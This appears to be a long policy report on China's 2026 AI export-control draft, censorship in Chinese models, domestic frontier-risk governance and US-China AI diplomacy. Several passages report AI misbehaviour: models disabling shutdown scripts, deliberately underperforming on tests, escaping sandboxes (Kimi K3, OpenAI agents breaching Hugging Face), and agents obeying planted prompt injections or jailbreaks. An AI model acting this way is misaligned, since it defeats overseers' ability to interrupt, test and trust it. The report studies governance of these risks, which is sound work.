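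Suppose Indonesia's health ministry wanted a Chinese model to summarize patient records. It could download Kimi K3 without Chinese government approval. It could also use ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, over the internet, but the records would then pass through Baidu's servers. If the ministry asked Baidu to install ERNIE on site in Jakarta to keep the records there, Baidu would need an ordinary licence. The rule would be strictest for governments that want a closed Chinese model under their own control, although many of them could use an open one instead.

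The commerce ministry also promised "more convenience and support" to WAICO members for exports needed for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This is the first sign that membership could bring easier access to controlled Chinese technology. Because officials can refuse a licence, easier access would give states a reason to join that open weights do not. Favouring members is in some tension with China's opposition to "exclusive groups", though WAICO is open to any state. The benefit is still hypothetical, since the ministry has not explained what the support would be and the treaty is not yet in force.

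### What has changed since October

One part of the policy, a registration requirement, took effect immediately on 16 October. Exporters must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting its owner come under foreign control. MOFCOM asks for the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must also register deals that were already under way when the rule appeared.

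Registration requires informing the government, which is a much lighter duty than getting its permission. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics stressed that in most cases export control does not mean an export ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). But officials will also learn from the register who is buying what before they settle the final rules.

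The public could comment until 15 November, and registration continues until a final catalogue takes effect. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have continued to publish models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported six days after the draft that anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is mildly reassuring. A harder test will come when a company wants to publish a model that outperforms every other model in China and the ministry has to decide whether the licence is really automatic.

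### Safety or ownership?

Beijing defends the controls mainly as a safety measure. The commerce ministry warned that terrorists or criminals could use malware-writing AI against power grids, defence systems and government networks. It said the controls aimed to keep AI under human control. It added that it had revised the catalogue regularly since 2001, that other major economies have similar controls and that the draft targets no particular country.

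The argument for the malware ban is strong. A responsible government should not let companies sell tools that invent new attacks, and the Action Plan's call for openness applied only to "non-sensitive" resources. If China had listed only such tools, critics would struggle to accuse it of breaking a promise.

Safety explains the rest of the draft less well. A criminal can misuse a published model more easily than one that Baidu has installed in a Jakarta hospital, because the criminal can download the published model anonymously and remove its safeguards. Yet the draft would give publication an automatic licence and require an ordinary one for the hospital installation. A rule written mainly to prevent misuse would do the reverse. Parameter count is also a poor measure of danger, since a well-trained small model can be more capable than a badly trained large one.

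The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. Rong traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent whose developers built it in China, then moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. The events that now require registration include transfers of ownership and changes of control, as in the Manus case. Rong concludes that Chinese AI governance has entered a phase that puts "technological sovereignty" first.

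The draft's effect matters more to a poor country than the motive behind it. Most governments of the Global South want to use Chinese models cheaply, not to buy the companies that make them, and the draft leaves them free to use the models. On that reading, the exemptions preserve most of what China promised. China had reportedly discussed closing its best models to foreigners, but then proposed something much milder.

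Even with the exemptions, a Chinese company would have to apply for a licence before publishing a new frontier model, and the same officials could later replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one. No treaty or outside body would stop them, so the exemptions add little to China's credibility.

### Censorship inside the models

A foreign government also has to trust the answers its citizens get from a Chinese model. Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover services offered only abroad, but developers usually sell or publish the same model in both markets.

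For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did reply, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The gap appeared in both English and Chinese, so differences in the language of the training data cannot fully explain it.

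Chinese models can still censor answers and repeat Communist Party narratives when users run them on their own servers. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. The centre had an interest in this result because it belongs to a government competing with China, but Pan and Xu found a similar pattern with different questions. The amount of censorship also varies by model and language. The centre found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

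Retraining can remove much of the censorship from a Chinese model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 called R1 1776. Its experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and it trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. On a test set of more than 1,000 examples, the new version answered questions that the original had avoided, and it reasoned about as well as before. Perplexity designed and marked this test itself. The work also took engineers, computing power and a good list of censored topics, and a small education ministry may have none of these. Censorship of a topic that nobody had thought to check would be particularly hard to correct.

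All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how Kimi K3 behaves. They are still a good reason for a government to test a Chinese model before using it in schools, news services or advice to voters, though there is much less to worry about in uses such as scheduling cranes at a port.

American models are not politically neutral either. The companies that make them decide which subjects they avoid, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what he considered ideological bias. But that order covers only federal purchases and does not forbid companies to publish models that criticize the president. The evidence clearly favours American models on criticism of the home government.

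### Whom the public trusts

Neither the United States nor China is widely trusted to regulate AI, according to the largest comparable survey on the subject. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 37 per cent trusted the United States, 27 per cent trusted China and 53 per cent trusted the European Union.

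The sample covered rich countries as well as developing ones such as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, so the median hides a good deal of variation. Trust in a government's ability to regulate also differs from trust that it will keep supplying its technology. A Kenyan could think Chinese rules too harsh and still expect Chinese models to remain available.

General opinion of China was more favorable at about the same time. The Democracy Perception Index, which the Alliance of Democracies published in May 2025, surveyed more than 110,000 people in 100 countries. China's net rating, the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one, was plus 14, while the United States' was minus 5. Respondents answered in April, just after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, which probably lowered the American score. The survey did not ask about AI.

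In early 2025, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked 2,023 people in Southeast Asia from government, business, universities, civil society and the media whether their region should choose the United States or China if it had to align with one. Just over 52 per cent chose the United States and just under 48 per cent chose China. A year earlier, China had been narrowly ahead. Because the majority preference reversed within a year, the survey is weak support for either country's claim to lasting leadership.

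The three surveys measure different things, but together they suggest that China has more general goodwill than trust on AI. All three came before the American suspension of June 2026 and the Chinese draft of October, so they cannot show which did more damage.

### Which supplier is steadier?

Judged only on conduct in 2026, China was more predictable than the United States. The American order in June came without public warning. China published a draft with numerical thresholds and a list of exemptions, and gave the public a month to comment. Nobody lost access to a model they were already using. Blablová's view that American policy could make China look like the steadier partner is reasonable on this evidence.

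It rests on a short record, though, and China's conduct in other industries is less reassuring. Geopolitechs describes an earlier revision of the same catalogue that tightened control over technology for extracting gallium and making battery materials. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need for magnets and electronics, then suspended them the following month as part of a trade truce with Washington. Buyers in countries with no part in the dispute had to wait for its outcome. China has used its control of minerals as a bargaining tool, and it could do the same with AI once foreigners depend enough on Chinese systems.

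The American system has some protections that the Chinese one lacks. An American company can challenge an export order in court, newspapers can investigate it, and Congress can question the officials responsible. These protections did not help foreign customers during the nineteen days in June, but over several years they make an arbitrary policy harder to sustain than it would be in China, where companies rarely defy the government in public.

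Neither China nor the United States is a credible supplier of frontier AI. China comes closer with the models it has already published, because it cannot withdraw them. Anyone who uses closed models or cloud services from either country depends on the continued goodwill of that country's government. A cautious health ministry could reasonably run a downloaded Chinese model for routine work, check its answers on sensitive subjects, and keep an American or European service ready as a replacement.

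## How China handles frontier risk at home

A ministry that downloads a Chinese model relies on someone having checked it for dangerous abilities before release. These checks matter more now that the best Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) that Britain's AI Security Institute was using to examine it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

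Other governments would have little reason to follow China on frontier risk if it neglected the danger in its own laboratories. Chinese officials now describe the gravest risks plainly, but they require developers to do little about them.

### What Xi means by control

Chinese officials have asked for "controllable" AI for years. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

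The language became more specific in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi mentioned loss of control of AI specifically, although Xi had raised loss of control in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In Washington in September, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

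Arcesati is not convinced that Xi shares AI safety researchers' main worry, that a capable system might pursue goals its developers never intended. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the Shanghai speech, seemed to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

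In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A government can take a risk seriously and still reject a rival's remedy for it, as Trump also did. But State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that same month that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern about what foreigners might do with AI gives Beijing a reason to build stronger models of its own.

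*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many official and expert statements about severe risk and presents them as encouraging. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The statements show that Chinese officials can discuss catastrophe openly, which was less clear a few years ago, but they are weak evidence about what a Chinese laboratory must do before releasing a model.

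### The Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of the risks. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, has published a new edition every September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

| Edition | Notable content on severe risk |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power; AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
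| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI is already starting to improve itself; models may deceive their testers; agents may launch cyberattacks on their own |

The 2024 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* treated loss of control as a future possibility that could not be ruled out. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recounts reports of recent incidents. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task. Others realized they were in a test and deliberately did worse to get a more favourable result, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable.

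TC260 describes cyberattackers who need little skill and give an AI system orders in plain language. It also describes a separate danger, that an AI agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself that breaking into a system would help. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risk and loss of control.

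These passages are far more candid than point 10 of the Action Plan, which does not mention loss of control. Chinese officials therefore understood the problem better than the plan they presented to the world suggests. The new edition also names WAICO as a platform for cooperation on safety, which WAICO's published priorities barely cover.

The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said this of the second edition but thought it might preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations. In an interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the third edition was not mandatory law but that regulators could use it as a yardstick for companies. That gives it some force in China, where companies depend on officials' goodwill. Yet a company cannot easily tell which of the framework's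 many recommendations an official will care about, and the text calls promoting innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risk, it promises only to study guidelines that others might agree to.

### What the law requires

China regulates AI in small steps, with separate rules for particular uses. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists 2026 rules on agents, companion chatbots, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. The table sets out the measures that come closest to addressing frontier risk.

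| Measure | Bearing on frontier risk | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on public AI services | Slight, since they mainly concern content | File the model with the regulator before launch |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | The state is to strengthen AI risk monitoring | None new |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Data poisoning, loss of control in operation | Improve detection, blocking and recovery |
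| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Cyberattacks, deception, loss of control | None |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Software that writes malware on its own | Get a licence before export, which is automatic for published weights |

The first measure has the most force. To file a chatbot with regulators, a company must show, among other things, that the chatbot refuses nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, most of which concern politics and other unacceptable content. Chinese regulators can therefore hold up a product until it passes a test, and they have chosen to test mostly for prohibited speech.

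The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no binding duties for developers, as *AI Safety in China #23* explains. The guidelines on AI agents come closer to addressing loss of control. They say users should have the final say over what an agent does, and developers should get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. But a company could claim to have complied after improving only slightly.

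Technical standards may add more detailed requirements. In May 2026 a TC260 working group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organizations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The committee has also proposed eight standards for AI agents, with six due in the next year or two. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, these focus on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, and include some measures for intervening in a running system. Many Chinese standards are voluntary unless a law or regulator refers to them. TC260's May 2026 guidelines on AI ethics and safety are explicitly for reference only, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

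A general AI law could change this. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, and Chinese experts have written drafts. But the regulator has so far preferred yearly revisions of the framework to new binding law, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

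### A safety institute that does not test

Britain and the United States set up government bodies to test frontier models. China's stated counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed study of it, and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and documents.

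They found a coalition of existing institutions, which its Chinese name calls a "network". Its members include:

- Tsinghua University, which provides the association's address and phone number;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre;
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry;
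- the China Center for Information Industry Development, under the same ministry.

The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues, because it had played little part in international AI policy. They suggest that it may handle administration or represent industrial development among members who worry about safety. Forming a coalition also spared the government from choosing one institution over its rivals.

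The best-known leaders are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Several of the experts had warned about catastrophic risk before addressing it became official policy. Singer and colleagues regard the association's creation as a victory for these experts, who they think may have influenced Xi.

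CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes and experts. It does not test frontier models, although some of its members do, and it cannot require developers to cooperate. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it mostly to gain a place in those discussions. In 2024 the Party had called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took to mean a domestic testing body. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, found that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

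Since then CnAISDA has mainly held events and gathered signatures. In July 2025 it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A year later CnAISDA organized a closed-door discussion of safety evaluation and standards for critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

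Two of CnAISDA's leaders may be gaining influence faster than the association itself. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, and Wei Kai of CAICT helps to lead it, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. If the group wrote a standard on testing for dangerous abilities and the CAC made it part of the filing process, that would achieve more than conference panels do. But China would still lack an official body that could run the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither China nor the United States yet has a mature system for governing frontier AI, and that without capable agencies, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

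### What companies and laboratories do

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance belonging to CAICT. The text closely resembled the commitments that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May, when they promised to publish the level of risk at which they would not release a model. CnAISDA issued a slightly stronger version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers judged that compliance with the Seoul promises was patchy everywhere and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

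The most serious Chinese work came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Evaluators set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, then place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and those in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further.

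The first round of tests covered seven areas, from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons to deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, the evaluators could not rule out that most models had reached the yellow zone. They used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so researchers elsewhere could compare the methods. The tests are progress because they apply thresholds, which the Action Plan lacks. But the laboratory has no authority over other developers. If it had placed Kimi K3 in the red zone, it could have published the result but could not have forced Moonshot to act on it.

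CAICT also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its assessments this year, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

Some companies became more careful in 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Attackers could use such a model to find flaws too, so Z.ai delayed publishing the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, though anyone could download them by late October. The delay gave defenders up to ten weeks to fix flaws before outsiders could run the model without supervision. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi had new curbs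 on offensive cyber work.

Z.ai's delay is one of the few cases of a Chinese company bearing a commercial cost for safety. But no law required it, and Axios found that Chinese laboratories were tuning open models for cyber tasks while some American companies were slowing releases over security concerns.

Open weights make frontier risk harder to manage because, as TC260 acknowledges, users can remove a model's safeguards and its developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 also criticizes closed models, because outsiders cannot check their safety rules. This criticism has some basis. When OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models had been less useful. Open models can help defenders a great deal, but their developers have to judge the risks correctly before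 publishing them.

### Grades and misuse tests

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade AI developers on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. The American companies xAI and Meta also received a D, so the grades differ more between the top three companies and the rest than between the two countries. No company got above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities. The graders rely heavily on published policies, so a company that publishes little is at a disadvantage even if its engineers are careful.

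Tests of the models themselves are better evidence. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a separate test, agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing. For example, an agent that sorts a minister's email might follow an order hidden in one of the messages.

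The centre has the same stake in these results as in those on censorship, and they date from September 2025, since when Chinese developers have released several more models. Concordia AI has no such stake, and its findings broadly agree. Its risk index combines how dangerous a model's abilities are with how well its safeguards hold. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk, while the risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. The falls suggest that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards fairly quickly when they try.

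Across all the developers Concordia AI followed, the highest risk recorded rose over the year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology and 50 per cent for loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its August update reported that the indices had risen severalfold. The loss-of-control result is the more worrying one for China because its existing rules give companies practice in making models refuse requests, which does little to stop an agent from disabling its own shutdown script.

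### Priorities or lateness?

The gap between what Chinese leaders say about frontier risk and what developers must do has two possible explanations. The leaders may care more about growth and controlling content than about that risk, or China may have come to the problem later because its developers were behind.

There is good evidence that frontier risk gets less attention in China than other AI concerns. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its view of AI and constrain Chinese companies and scientists. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), specialists on Chinese technology describe laboratories that treat safety as compliance and regulators who concentrate on content. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found Chinese experts and companies mostly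 occupied with American chip controls, model filing and copyright. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

That ranking also fits the second explanation. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. The timing of Xi's speech, Z.ai's delay and ByteDance's new department supports Lu's argument, since all three came in 2026, as Chinese models approached the frontier.

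China's lag does not fully explain this, though. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to dangerous abilities in September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Chinese developers had surpassed GPT-4 by the end of 2024, so if they were following the same path with a delay, they should have published similar policies by the middle of 2025. The only one published by then came from a state-backed laboratory, and AI Frontiers found in October that the companies had not kept their Seoul promises. The government's choices are even harder to explain by a lag. When it set up CnAISDA, it already had skilled evaluators and a filing system that could delay a launch, but it gave the association no power to test.

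Lateness therefore explains the companies' behaviour better than the state's. Engineers at Z.ai probably became cautious when they saw what their own model could do. Officials had written about loss of control since 2024 and had binding powers they could have used, but they put growth first. This may be changing. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 discussion, two American specialists on China said that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that its leaders had not made up their minds.

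The supervision would be a large job, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). But only a handful are near the frontier, and the government may soon have a convenient point to check them. Under the October draft, the export licence for publishing a top model's weights would be automatic. Officials could instead make it depend on an independent test for cyber and biological misuse. Moonshot and its rivals would object to the delay, and so would some foreign users, but China would have placed a binding limit on its own laboratories.

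## Frontier risk in China's diplomacy

Chinese regulators now describe models that deceive their testers and resist shutdown, but they wrote those descriptions mainly for Chinese companies. Other governments have to judge China by what it raises with them, signs and turns down. Since 2023 China has taken part in four AI summits, backed two new UN bodies on AI and held several rounds of talks with the United States.

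### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration is the strongest international text on severe AI risk that China has signed. It was issued at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration warns of catastrophic harm from both deliberate misuse and unintended failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

| Text | Content on severe risk | China | United States |
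|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on testing, the next day | Governments to help test new models before and after release | Not a party | Joined |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or evasion of human oversight | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
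| Paris statement, February 2025 | Safety and security in general terms | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Security in general terms, mostly through voluntary measures | Signed | Signed |

China has signed the three broad declarations but neither of the two texts that assigned work to governments. Britain limited the part of the Bletchley summit that produced the testing statement to a smaller group of like-minded governments, so China's absence from that statement was not a refusal. Seoul is a fairer test of China's willingness to sign, because Chinese delegates attended the ministerial meeting. The 27 countries and the EU that signed there agreed to develop proposals on when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed a parallel set of company commitments in Seoul that included a promise on severe risk,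 which the Chinese government did not match.

Beijing may have had a reasonable diplomatic objection to joining a process that the United States and its allies had designed. But China did not offer thresholds of its own, and its Action Plan fourteen months later contained none. The governments that signed in Seoul also made little progress, since the Paris statement included no thresholds.

China looked more cooperative than the United States and Britain in Paris because it signed the summit statement and they refused. But the French hosts had widened the agenda to jobs, energy and culture, and signing did not require a government to do anything about dangerous models. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States both signed an equally mild text, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. China had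 an opening to press for firmer terms on severe risk, but the final text shows no sign that it did.

### Scientists and testers

China has been more willing to support shared science. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, but recommends no policies. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of CnAISDA, was a senior adviser. China also backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States did not.

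This support requires little of China, but it has some value. An official in Beijing who wants stricter tests can more easily cite a report that a Chinese nominee helped shape than an American one.

China does not take part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, so that a score means the same thing in each country. CnAISDA has no testers of its own, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could do the testing, uses British methods that the Chinese government has no say in choosing.

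Both sides lose something because British and American testers can examine Chinese models only after they are published, not during training, when a warning would be most useful.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies that China's Action Plan had supported a month earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any country, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel publishes a report each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

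The Assembly created both bodies by consensus, but the United States stopped cooperating when the panel's members came up for approval in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans and two Chinese members.

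China was plainly the better supporter of the UN here, but the vote was about who would sit on the panel, so it does not show that China was the better advocate on frontier risk. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory or see an unreleased model, so China accepted no new scrutiny by voting for it. The Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Dialogue's topics include safe and trustworthy systems and human oversight, alongside skills gaps, human rights and open-source models. Loss of control would fit under the first two, but a government would have to raise it.

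China could use its own evidence to raise severe risk in a forum it helped to build. It could ask the panel to study models that break out of their test environments, and share what the Chinese company Moonshot learned from Kimi K3's escape in August. Doing so would somewhat damage Moonshot's reputation.

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Americans would have had few people to ask about technical matters, such as how Chinese laboratories test whether a model can help someone work with pathogens. Chinese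 officials also used the meeting to complain about American technology restrictions, and the two governments issued no joint statement.

Six months later, at the APEC summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The commitment is narrow, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to confirm it, but it is the clearest agreement the two countries have reached about a catastrophic use of AI.

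### From Beijing to Washington

The talks lapsed when Trump took office and resumed in 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asks whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

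Each side suspected the other's motives. In July, Reuters reported plans for US-China talks on the risks of frontier models, which would be the first on AI under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was pulling ahead, particularly after the WAICO agreement was signed (Asia Times, 2026). In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

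The first AI session took place that month during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry listed it alongside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This made AI a regular item in talks that both governments care about. It also meant that either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain concessions on other issues, such as soybeans or chips.

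Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the governments would continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House's and China's State Council's wording side by side. The two versions are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had said that the leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

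Neither leader would consider slowing AI development. Trump had dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Beijing had called Amodei's warnings a ploy to help America. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Xi asked for joint efforts against "misuse or malicious use", where the two governments' interests are close because neither wants criminals to have better cyberweapons.

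### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent set out more ambitious aims for the dialogue. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If Chinese and American testers did compare methods, the two countries would be working together on testing, which China has so far done outside the international network.

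Relations were less friendly in the days around the summit. On 16 November the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, China News Service reported. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

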